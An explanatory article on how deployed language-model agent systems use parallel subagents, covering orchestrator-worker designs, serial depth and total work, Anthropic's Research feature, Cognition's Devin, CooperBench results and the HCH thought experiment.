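# Parallel subagents in deployed language-model agent systems: what has been split, what had to stay in sequence, and how the systems compare with HCH

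## Background: agents, subagents, serial depth and HCH

A parallel subagent system is a group of language models in which one model divides a task, hands the parts to other models that work at the same time, and combines their results. Developers have built such systems since 2024, mainly for web research and writing software. Some tasks are easy to split this way, such as looking up the same fact about fifty companies. Designing one program is often harder to split because each decision depends on earlier ones, and many tasks fall somewhere in between. Much of the published evidence comes from companies that sell the systems, so it matters what each figure measures and against which baseline. The systems also resemble HCH, a thought experiment from AI safety research in which a person answers hard questions by consulting copies of themselves.

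### Agents and context windows

On its own, a language model turns one piece of text into another. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results until it stops. A tool is ordinary software, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line, that the model triggers by writing a request in a fixed format. Claude Code, the coding product of the AI company Anthropic, runs a Claude model in this loop, starting with the user's prompt and continuing until the task is complete. Developers call the software around the model the harness. It carries out the tool calls, passes text to and from the model, and starts further agents when a model requests them.

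Many programs that use language models are not agents in this sense. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) distinguishes agents from "workflows", where a programmer has fixed the path in advance. For example, a program that always has a model write an advertisement and then translate it is a workflow. An agent given a bug report may read three files or thirty, and nobody has decided beforehand which ones.

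The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that companies charge for. Every turn of the loop adds text to the window, including the request, search results and files the agent opened but didn't need. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of building a new feature in a large codebase. Side tasks keep coming up, such as tracing how an existing service handles logins or finding the shared function that formats dates. The agent needs only a one-line answer from each, but if it does the searching itself, everything it reads stays in the window, slows its responses and raises the bill.

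A long context also lowers the quality of a model's work. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a documentation page for the coding agent Codex, uses the term "context pollution" for useful information getting buried under logs and exploration notes, and "context rot" for the drop in performance as a conversation fills with less relevant detail. A bigger context window delays context pollution but doesn't prevent context rot.

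### Subagents, and two reasons to use them

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts for one part of a task, normally with its own context window. In a guide for developers, Anthropic recommends subagents for two purposes, "context management and parallelization". For the first, it recommends using a subagent in Claude Code when a side task would flood the main conversation with material that nobody will look at again. The subagent reads the material in its own window and returns only a summary. Parallelization saves time, since two subagents can read two sets of files at once.

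A subagent can keep the main agent's context window clean without saving time, as when one subagent reads fifty files while the main agent waits. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), subagents run one after another unless a developer explicitly makes them parallel. Without that step, the developer pays for several agents but the system runs no faster. OpenAI warns that subagents use more tokens than a comparable run with one agent, because each does its own model and tool work. OpenAI also suggests starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, since several agents that edit code at once can produce conflicting changes.

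Developers can also keep unneeded text out of the context window without subagents. More recently, Anthropic has advised developers that using fewer subagents, and loading text and tools into the main agent only when it needs them, can improve quality while cutting cost and delay.

### The orchestrator-worker cycle

The orchestrator is the agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Developers also call it the lead agent, manager or planner. A subagent that only executes is often called a worker. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a full version of the cycle, and most later systems use variations of it.

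1. The orchestrator reads the request and writes a plan. In Anthropic's system it saves the plan outside its context window, because the window loses text once it passes 200,000 tokens and the plan has to survive.
2. It writes a task description for each subagent. Anthropic found that each description needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. A new subagent normally hasn't seen the conversation that led up to the task, so it has to guess at whatever the description leaves out.
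3. The harness starts the subagents. Each one searches, evaluates what comes back and chooses its next query without reference to the others.
4. Each subagent returns a handoff, a report of its findings that is much shorter than the material it read. In the 2025 system the orchestrator waits for the slowest subagent before it does anything else.
5. The orchestrator reads the handoffs and decides whether they are enough. If they leave a gap, it can revise the plan and start more subagents, which sends the cycle back to the second step.
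6. It combines the findings into one answer.

Subagents return short reports to keep the orchestrator's context window clear, but these reports leave things out. Anthropic's 2026 guide describes a code review with separate subagents for security and architecture. If the security subagent finds a flaw in how the program checks logins, and the flaw affects the architecture, the other subagent can learn of it only if the orchestrator identifies it as relevant and passes it on. Anthropic adds that critical details often go missing after several such handoffs.

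Systems don't have to wait for every subagent to finish, and some no longer do. Claude Code's main agent can run subagents in the background and keep editing files while their results arrive. The decision in the fifth step is harder to remove, because a second round of subagents can't start until the first round's results have been read. A system that runs ten searches at once within a round still has to run its rounds in order.

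### Two starting points from late 2024

The name "orchestrator-workers" comes from Anthropic's December 2024 post, which listed the pattern among a handful of designs that the company had seen its customers use. Schluntz and Zhang also described a simpler pattern, parallelization, which has two forms. In "sectioning" a program runs independent parts of a task at once, and in "voting" it runs the same task several times to get several answers. In orchestrator-workers, a central model chooses the parts after seeing the input, whereas in parallelization a programmer fixes them in advance. Their example is a change to a codebase, where the number of files to edit depends on the change. They still classed the pattern as a workflow, and their general advice was to find the simplest solution possible and add complexity only when it demonstrably helps. Anthropic later published sample code in *Orchestrator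 workers* (2024).

A month earlier, Microsoft had published a working system, *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), in which an orchestrator directs four specialists: one operates a web browser, one opens files, one writes code, and one (an ordinary program with no language model) runs the code. The orchestrator keeps a task ledger of known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out, educated guesses, and a plan. Before every move, it also answers five questions in a progress ledger: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction to give that agent. If the team stalls for more than two turns, the orchestrator stops, reflects on what went wrong, rewrites the task ledger, including the plan, and has all the agents clear their contexts before they start again.

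Magentic-One ran its specialists one at a time. The orchestrator answers the fourth question, "Which agent should speak next?", by naming a single agent. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who include several of the Microsoft researchers behind Magentic-One, confirm that the orchestrator invokes the specialists "in turn". They considered it impractical to run steps of one plan in parallel when the system works out its plan as it goes. Magentic-One is an ancestor of today's systems in its planning and delegation, but it has no parallel subagents.

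Using OpenAI's 2024 models GPT-4o and o1-preview, Magentic-One solved 38% of the test set of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps and several tools to answer. GPT-4 alone had solved about 7%, and people 92%. Fourney and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed or replaced. On GAIA's validation questions, performance fell by 31% when they swapped the orchestrator for one that only picks the next speaker, with no ledgers or plan, and by between 21% and 39% when they removed any one specialist. The first result is decent evidence that written plans and progress checks help. The second is weaker evidence that splitting work between agents helps, because removing the file specialist also removes the ability to open files. The team left the comparison with a single agent to future research. They estimated that a task might cost several dollars and take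 tens of minutes.

### Serial depth and total work

How much time can parallel agents save? Computer scientists answer this for parallel programs with two quantities, and both carry over. Total work, W, is the number of steps that all agents take together, and it sets the cost. Serial depth, D, is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step must wait for the one before, and it sets the shortest possible running time. If p agents each take one step at a time, the number of time steps T obeys

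T ≥ max(W / p, D).

The first term holds because p agents can finish at most p steps at a time. The second holds because a step cannot start until the steps it depends on have finished, however many agents are available.

T also has an upper bound if no agent ever sits idle while a step is ready to run. At any moment, either all p agents are busy, which can happen at most W / p times, or every ready step is under way, which shortens the longest remaining chain by one step and so can happen at most D times. T is therefore at most W / p + D, which is never more than twice the lower bound. Real subagents fall a little short of the no-idling assumption, because the notes on a half-finished branch are in one agent's context window and another agent can't simply take over.

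A request for information on ten companies might need 12 lookups per company, each depending on the one before. A single agent takes 120 steps. With ten subagents, the orchestrator takes one step to divide the task, the subagents take 12 steps in parallel, and the orchestrator takes one more to combine the results. The serial depth is 14 and the total work is 122 steps, so the job runs about 8.6 times faster for two extra steps of work. Five agents would need at least 25 steps (122 / 5, rounded up), but the best they can do is 26, because four of them are idle while one divides the task and combines the results.

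If one of the companies needs 40 lookups, total work rises only to 150, but serial depth jumps to 42. Nine subagents finish after 12 steps and wait 28 more for the tenth, and the speed-up over a single agent drops to about 3.5. Adding subagents helps only if the orchestrator can split the long branch. If the 40 lookups are really four independent runs of ten, thirteen subagents bring the depth back to 14, but if each lookup depends on the answer to the previous one, the depth stays at 42. Further rounds also add depth. Two rounds of 12 lookups, with one step in between to read the handoffs and decide what to ask next, give a depth of 27. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has trained a system using a measure of this kind, which it calls "critical steps".

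Counting steps is a crude measure of time, since one lookup can take a second and another a minute. It also leaves out the other reason to use subagents, which is that the results may not fit in one agent's context window. Suppose each lookup in the first version returns 2,000 tokens. The single agent accumulates 240,000 tokens of results, too many for the 200,000-token window of Anthropic's 2025 system, while each of the ten subagents holds 24,000.

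A system can save time without dividing the task. After ruling out parallel steps within one plan, Zhang and colleagues ran three complete Magentic-One teams on the same GAIA question and took the first answer to arrive. This saves time because some routes to an answer are shorter than others, and nobody has to know in advance which is shortest, though each route still takes as long as before. For example, to find which two US presidential birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east, one team might look up the towns on Wikipedia and then search for coordinates over many rounds, while another finds a page listing the birthplaces and writes a short script to fetch every coordinate. Three teams were 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as one, with no loss of accuracy, and cost 1.7 to 1.8 times as much. Five teams were 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast as one and cost 2.2 to 2.6 times as much.

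### HCH

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave HCH its name in 2016. The letters stand for "Humans Consulting HCH", and the definition is recursive on purpose. Picture a person with a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as that same person would answer it if they, too, had the machine. So the person can consult a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit. Christiano meant it as a precise way to specify a person's considered judgment, and it has several variants. A small piece of such a tree might look like this, with every line a question put to the same person:

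```
Should the town replace its old bridge?
├── How many more years will the old bridge last?
│   ├── What did the last inspection find?
│   └── How fast does this kind of steel corrode?
└── What would a new bridge cost if it had to open within eight years?
```

HCH resembles an orchestrator with subagents, but it is not purely parallel, because a person can use the answer to one question when writing the next. The last question in the tree mentions eight years, and the person at the top could only have written it after hearing the answer to the first. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a training method based on this kind of delegation that also asks questions in sequence. A person facing a question Q finds a useful subquestion, a model answers it, and the two repeat this a fixed number of times before the person answers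 Q.

Serial depth depends heavily on whether people ask their subquestions all at once or one at a time. Suppose a tree goes three levels down and everyone above the bottom level asks three subquestions, which makes 40 people, 27 of them at the bottom. Each person at the bottom takes one step to answer. If everyone else spends one step sending out all three questions and one step combining the replies, total work is 53 steps and serial depth is 7. If everyone instead waits for each reply before writing the next question, total work and serial depth are both 79 steps, because no two steps can overlap. In the thought experiment, waiting for replies takes no time because the machine answers instantly.

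## Anthropic's Research feature: parallel web search with one agent combining the results

The Research feature in Anthropic's assistant Claude runs the full orchestrator-worker cycle to answer one question. It searches the web, the user's Google Workspace files and any other connected services, then returns a report with citations. Only the searching happens in parallel. One agent plans the work, decides when to stop and puts the answer together.

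### One query from start to finish

Anthropic illustrates the 2025 system with a request to find AI agent companies. The lead agent first reasons in writing about which tools suit the request, how complex it is, how many subagents it needs and what each should do. It then saves the plan to memory and starts the subagents. One might search for companies that sell coding agents, and another for companies that sell customer-service agents.

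Each subagent starts with a short, broad search. Anthropic had to ask for this in the prompt because agents tended to start with long, specific queries that returned few results. After each set of results, the subagent again reasons in writing about their quality, what is missing and how to refine the next query. When it has enough information, it sends the lead agent a list of companies. The lead agent merges the lists and decides whether to start another round of subagents.

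Once the lead agent has enough information, the system passes the findings to a separate citation agent, which uses the report and its source documents to work out where each citation belongs. The citation agent can't start earlier because it needs the finished text. Every run therefore has to complete the planning, the longest subagent search, the combining and the citation pass in sequence.

### Dividing the question

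Some questions divide easily into separate tasks. Anthropic's example is finding every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The multi-agent system split this into tasks for subagents and found the correct answers, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Finding one company's board barely helps with finding another's, so the subagents had little need to communicate. The results are also short and easy to combine, and a mistake about one company doesn't affect the entries for the others.

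A topic like the semiconductor shortage has no such list of parts to divide among subagents. In early versions, the lead agent could give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Each interpretation was reasonable, but none of the subagents could see what the others had chosen. Anthropic's remedy was to have the lead agent write detailed task descriptions. This makes the lead agent's job harder, because it has to divide the topic before any agent has read much about it. If it divides the topic badly, it can correct the mistake only by running a second round of research.

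Early lead agents were also bad at judging how much help a question needed. They started as many as 50 subagents for simple queries. Agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, distracted one another with constant updates, and carried on after they had found enough. Anthropic responded by writing rules of thumb into the prompt:

| Type of question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
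| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 subagents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | more than 10 subagents | no figure given |

At the top of the range for comparisons, four subagents make 60 calls in total, but no subagent makes more than 15 in sequence. For simple fact-finding, extra agents would add task descriptions and handoffs while saving very little time. The model chooses how to split a question, but people at Anthropic set roughly how many agents and calls to use.

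### What the 90.2% result measures

In an internal evaluation by Anthropic, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Sonnet is smaller and cheaper than Opus, so the gain didn't come from using better models. But Anthropic hasn't published the evaluation, and its account doesn't give the number of questions or either score. If 90.2% is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

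Anthropic does explain how it grades research reports in general. It started with about 20 queries that reflected real use. A language model scores each report from 0 to 1 on whether the claims match the sources, the citations are correct, the report is complete, the sources are good, and the agent used its tools sensibly. Human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose pages written to rank well in search engines over more reliable but lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the prompts, which helped.

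A bigger problem with the comparison is that the two sides didn't have equal token budgets. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks agents to locate hard-to-find information on the web. The number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens".

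A single agent might have caught up if it had searched for four times as long, but it might not have used the extra tokens well. Once its context window fills up, it has to drop or summarise what it has read, whereas each subagent starts with an empty one. The 80% figure can't settle this, because it is a correlation on a different benchmark. A run might use many tokens because the agent is exploring productively, or because the harness let it continue for longer. An experiment with equal token budgets is needed to separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of doing more of it, and other researchers have since run one.

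Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. A better model can replace some of the extra tokens, so I would not assume that the 90.2% gap between 2025 systems will hold for late-2026 models.

Anthropic recommends multi-agent systems only for tasks valuable enough to justify the cost. It also advises against them when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work.

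### Time saved, and time spent waiting

The first versions of Research ran their searches one after another, which Anthropic calls "painfully slow". Its engineers then had the lead agent start three to five subagents at once, and had each subagent make at least three tool calls at the same time. On complex questions, this shortened the research by as much as 90%.

A 90% cut in time is a tenfold speed-up, which is close to the most this arrangement could deliver. Five subagents making three calls each have 15 calls in progress, so searching could be at most 15 times as fast. For the whole run to be ten times as fast, planning, combining and other steps that can't overlap must have taken less than 4% of the original time. Subagents could make more than three calls at once, which raises the limit somewhat. Still, the 90% is probably a best case, from questions where searching took nearly all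 the time, and Anthropic gives no typical figure. It also doesn't report how much of the saving came from running subagents in parallel and how much from calling several tools at once. A single agent can also call several tools at once, so some of the saving didn't depend on subagents.

The lead agent waited for every subagent, so the risk of a delay grew with the number of subagents. If each subagent independently has a 5% chance of getting stuck, the chance that at least one of n subagents gets stuck is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three and 40% for ten.

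Waiting also keeps useful information from the agents that need it. Suppose one subagent discovers early on that two companies on the list have merged. The others may keep searching for both, because subagents can't communicate with each other and the lead agent can't redirect them while they run. Anthropic considered letting agents work asynchronously and start new subagents whenever they needed them. It expected the gains to justify this eventually, but warned that asynchronous work would make it harder to coordinate results, keep the agents' information consistent and stop errors from spreading.

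### Why the writing went back to one agent

*Open Deep Research* (2025) describes a research system built by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. An orchestrator sends subagents to research separate subtopics. In earlier versions, subagents also wrote the sections of the final report in parallel. This was fast, but the reports were "disjoint" because the agents writing the sections weren't well coordinated. LangChain kept the parallel research but had a single model call write the report at the end, using the research brief and all the findings.

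Sections of a report depend on each other in ways that search results don't. A list of a company's directors stays correct whatever another subagent finds. But the writer of the third section needs to know which terms the first two explained, which examples they used and what they concluded, and agents that write at the same time have to guess. LangChain published no measurements of the problem, and a detailed shared outline might have reduced it. The result is consistent with Anthropic's design, in which one agent also combines the findings. LangChain connects it to a warning against parallel subagents from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published in the same week as Anthropic's post.

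A single writer can use only what the subagents pass on. In LangChain's system, each subagent finishes with an extra model call that turns its raw material into a detailed answer with sources, leaving out failed tool calls and irrelevant pages. Before LangChain took such measures, long search results tended to bring the system close to its context limits. Anthropic suggests that for some kinds of output, such as code, reports and charts, the subagent save its full work to a file and give the lead agent a short reference to it, so the content doesn't lose detail as agents retell it.

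LangChain also found a benefit of subagents that doesn't come from speed. It asked a single agent to compare how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind approach AI safety. The agent searched for information on all three companies at once and got the results back as one long block of text. It then had to write its next three queries with all of that text in its context, even though reading about OpenAI's work on reward modelling doesn't help it search for DeepMind's views on political philosophy. LangChain noticed that a single agent with several topics also ran fewer searches on each before it stopped. This agent was already searching in parallel, but it lacked a separate context window for each company.

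Other questions can't be divided into parts. According to LangChain, a system comparing two products can research each one separately, but checking whether a claim is true can take repeated searches in one area, where the quality of the sources matters much more than breadth. LangChain therefore lets its orchestrator choose a single line of research when a question doesn't split.

### Research systems in 2026

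Newer systems have kept this arrangement. LangChain's documentation, as of June 2026, shows developers how to build an agent that delegates research to subagents with isolated contexts, assesses their findings, and combines them into one report with citations. Anthropic released Claude Science, a desktop app for researchers, on June 30, 2026. According to R&D World, it has a coordinating agent that starts specialist subagents, and a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations before the user gets the results. The reviewer has a broader job than the 2025 citation agent, which placed citations in a finished report.

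In *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026), an early user at the University of Virginia describes trying the app on a literature review and a small data project. The user reports that the app worked alone for a couple of hours. It didn't get everything right in one go, but the user called it a "step change" from how they would have done the work before. This is a first impression from launch day, and we can't tell from it how much the subagents contributed.

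### A DNA search with 949 agent sessions

Anthropic has also used parallel agents on a much larger search. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports that Claude found an unusual enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The scientists asked for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, takes the details of the search from Anthropic's preprint. Agents running Claude Mythos 5 worked through a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input, using 215.6 million tokens over 949 sessions. On each task, one agent planned and did the work and a second reviewed it. The agents also opened new tasks as they went, apparently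 without the fixed rounds of the 2025 Research system. They collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

News coverage, such as The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), rounds this to about 950 agents over 21 hours. That figure is the total for the whole period. The average number working at once equals the number of sessions started per hour multiplied by their average length in hours. About 44 sessions started per hour, so if they lasted half an hour on average, about 22 were running at once on average. The average session used about 227,000 tokens.

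Like the list of board members, this search divides well because an agent can examine one enzyme's neighbours without waiting for the results on another. The discovery itself took a chain of dependent steps, which a single agent carried out. Constantin recounts that the agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats, checked whether any known system looked similar, and went through published research before writing up the find. Running many sessions made it more likely that some agent would reach that stretch of DNA.

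The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNA molecules. They don't yet know what the system does and haven't shown that its enzyme is active.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that Claude found the pattern first. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In October he told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding." He had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).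 He doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic denies that its team learned from his conversations, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. His work is unpublished, so outsiders can't yet compare the two findings.

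If Mestre simply found the pattern first, the agents still found it, but the case is weaker evidence that they can find things human specialists miss. If people steered the agents more than Anthropic says, the agents deserve credit for the sifting but less for deciding where to look. Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, leans towards the second view. Recul quotes him as calling such systems "really good at grunt work" when specialists direct them, and he points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic says its people supplied only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work.

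Other biologists objected to calling the result a discovery at all. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* describes a widely shared post in which one of them argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic's scientists are still running experiments to determine what this cluster does.

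## Cognition's Devin: the case for keeping one agent in charge of changes

Anthropic's Research feature lets many agents read but has one agent write the answer. Programming is harder to divide this way because so much of the work is writing. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, takes a programming task, works on its own computer in the cloud and submits a pull request. This is a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before they are added to the codebase. In June 2025 Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, argued that developers should avoid parallel subagents by default. By April 2026 Devin could start and manage other Devins, but Yan still advised developers to let only one agent write changes.

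### The Flappy Bird example

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines an agent asked to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game where the player steers a bird between green pipes. The agent asks one subagent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

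Copying the original request to both subagents would probably keep Mario out of this game, but in a real product the request is rarely one line. The user and the agent may have exchanged many messages, and the agent has probably read files and run commands before deciding how to split the work. Any of those details can change what a subtask means, so Yan's first principle is to share full agent traces, the complete record of what an agent read and did.

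Even with the main agent's full trace, two subagents can draw the bird and the background in different styles, because nobody specified a style and neither subagent can see the other's work. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". In ordinary code, these decisions include how to handle an empty input or which existing pattern to follow. The main agent could settle some of them in advance, but many only come up once an agent starts writing the code.

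Human engineers sort out such clashes by talking. Yan thought the agents of 2025 couldn't do this reliably, but expected the ability to come "for free" as single agents got better at communicating with people.

Yan also pointed out that in 2024 many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous, and by 2025 a single model more often did both jobs.

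### One agent with a compressed history

Yan's simplest alternative is a single agent that works through the whole task in order, so every action can take into account all the earlier ones. This gives up all the time savings of running agents in parallel, since serial depth then equals total work. In the jxnl.co interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, Yan also describes a chain of subagents, where the second starts only after the first has finished, and can see everything the first did.

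On a long task, the history outgrows the context window. Yan proposes using a second model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions. Cognition fine-tuned a smaller model to do this, and Yan warns that the compression is hard to get right. It can lose an important detail, just as a subagent's report can. But only one agent makes decisions at any time, so two agents can't make conflicting decisions at the same time.

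Yan did accept subagents that only answer questions, which was how Claude Code used them at the time. Running several in parallel still seemed risky to him, because they might return conflicting answers. Anthropic described its parallel web searchers the next day, and Yan later agreed that the approach first worked for agents that only read.

### CooperBench: two agents and two overlapping features

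Yan's post contains no measurements. Half a year later, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents work side by side. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries, and each consists of two small features to add to the same codebase. Each of two agents sees the description of only the feature it has to add and works in its own copy of the code. The two can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

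The researchers showed that every pair of features is compatible by writing a joint solution for each. But they chose features that touch the same code, and the solutions they wrote for the individual features conflict in 77% of the tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
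| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Across the five models, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents. In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

Messages didn't help much, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. With GPT-5, messages raised the share of successful merges from 14% to 20% in ordinary merges with git, the standard tool for combining code changes. After further automatic attempts to resolve conflicts, the share was 28% with or without messages. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write code that didn't fit together. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values to use. Yan described a very similar problem.

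Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. Only 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reprints an exchange in which one agent warns its partner that there will be a merge conflict if they both add the same section of code. The partner replies that it will add the complete section, including the first agent's part. The merged program kept the partner's faulty version and failed the tests. In cases like this, the partner already had the information, so sharing more might not have been enough.

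In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved 9 of 10 tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved 3. So people can divide these tasks successfully, but the agents struggle to coordinate. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed as a pair about half the time.

CooperBench is a harsh test of parallel coding because it has no orchestrator, the agents don't see each other's traces, and the features overlap by design. The losses should be smaller on work that splits into independent parts.

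### What changed with newer models

In May 2026 the project behind the benchmark repeated the test with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. The *team-harness ablation report* (ProKil, 2026) found that, on a subset of 50 tasks, a single agent solved 24 and two agents with only messages solved 13. The two agents again solved 46% fewer, so a stronger model alone hadn't closed the gap.

Better arrangements for sharing code did close the gap. On the full benchmark, CooperBench (2026) reports 56% for one agent, 51% for two agents sharing a git repository, and 61% for a team with a lead. The lead builds one feature, then pulls in the other agent's work and tests the combination. The team also has a shared task list and a shared folder. On the 50-task version, the team solved 31 tasks with both, 20 without the task list, and 15 without the folder.

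These results support Yan's advice to share context and leave the final changes to one agent, but also show that two agents writing in parallel can beat one. The team was slower, however, taking 4 minutes 23 seconds on the median task against 3 minutes 50 for the single agent, because the lead typically worked for more than two minutes after its partner had finished. A single agent might also have done better if it had spent a second agent's worth of effort checking its work, but the experiment didn't test this. Small differences in these results are unreliable, since on the 50-task subset, agents sharing git beat the single agent by 28 to 24 in one set of results and lost by 25 to 27 in another.

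CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), a set of lab notes, compares parallel and sequential work on the 14 pairs of features with the most overlap. A single agent solved 5 pairs, as did two agents working in sequence, with the second building on the first one's finished code. When a planner divided the code between parallel agents, they solved 2, and 12 of the 14 merges had conflicts. The planner had to predict which lines each feature would change, which agents only discover by writing the code. The agents' versions conflicted even on ten pairs whose reference solutions don't, because agents also edited shared lines such as imports.

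The best result, 8 of the 14 pairs solved, again came from agents working in sequence. The first agent left a test for its feature, and the second had to keep that test passing. But the developers designed this fix after studying failures on the same pairs, and on another 14 pairs it solved 8, while the plain sequence solved 9. All these results come from single runs on tiny samples.

Two other benchmarks suggest that the effect of adding agents depends on the model. *TeamBench* (2026) gives agents separate roles instead of having them write the same code in parallel. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, scored 35.6% alone and 37.8% in a team, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points in a team and two other models scored lower. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests planning for agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. A central planner with every agent's observations and history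 outperformed separate planners, and letting the separate planners exchange messages closed only part of the gap. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, although it fell less for strong models.

### A reviewer without the writer's context

Cognition released a reviewing agent, Devin Review, in January 2026, and soon had Devin automatically fix the problems the reviewer reported. Cognition's *Closing the Agent Loop* (2026) says that this "massively increased" the company's internal token spending on Devin, but that its pull requests now have far fewer bugs. Yan's *Multi-Agents* (2026) reports that the reviewer catches an average of 2 bugs in each pull request Devin writes, and that about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors or security vulnerabilities. Yan doesn't say how many of the reports were false alarms, or how many of the bugs ordinary tests would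 have caught.

Cognition found that review works best when the reviewer starts with none of the writer's context. One reason is that the reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it can question things the writer took for granted. If a user asked Devin for an insecure design, for example, the reviewer sees the insecure code without the instruction that led to it. The other reason is context rot, which affects Devin after hours of work. The reviewer reads only the changes and whatever else it needs to look up, so it is better at spotting subtle bugs.

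This qualifies Yan's original rule about sharing context. The rule is meant to stop agents from making incompatible changes, but the reviewer makes no changes. If it misunderstands the purpose of some code, it writes a mistaken comment, which Devin can reject because it still has the user's instructions. Yan says filtering the comments is essential to stop the agents from looping, doing work nobody asked for or disobeying the user.

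Yan gives no figures comparing reviewers that have the writer's context with reviewers that don't. He also plays down the risk that two agents running the same model share blind spots, arguing that modern training is good. This is weak reassurance, since a model that never learned to recognise some kind of flaw will probably miss it in both roles. Review also takes time, because it can't begin until there is code to read and often runs through several rounds, with new bugs found in each.

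### Asking a "smart friend"

Another design lets the agent doing the work consult a second model. In its code editor Windsurf, Cognition gave its small, fast model SWE-1.5 a "smart friend" tool for asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 questions. The weaker model had to decide when to ask, and it was bad at recognising when a task was beyond its ability.

Cognition got better answers from the stronger model by giving it a copy of the smaller model's full context and having the smaller model ask broad questions, such as "what should I do?". The stronger model also needed guidance, because it tended to guess when the smaller model hadn't opened an important file, instead of telling it to read the file and ask again. Although full context hinders a reviewer, it helps an adviser, which has to know what the writer is trying to do before it can suggest the next step.

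Yan concedes that SWE-1.5 wasn't good enough for the arrangement to work well, and that its successor, SWE-1.6, is better but still falls short. The arrangement worked best between two strong models. Cognition has run Claude and GPT together in its products and reports gains on the hardest problems, but gives no figures. With two strong models, the choice between them depends more on which is better at the particular job, such as debugging or writing tests.

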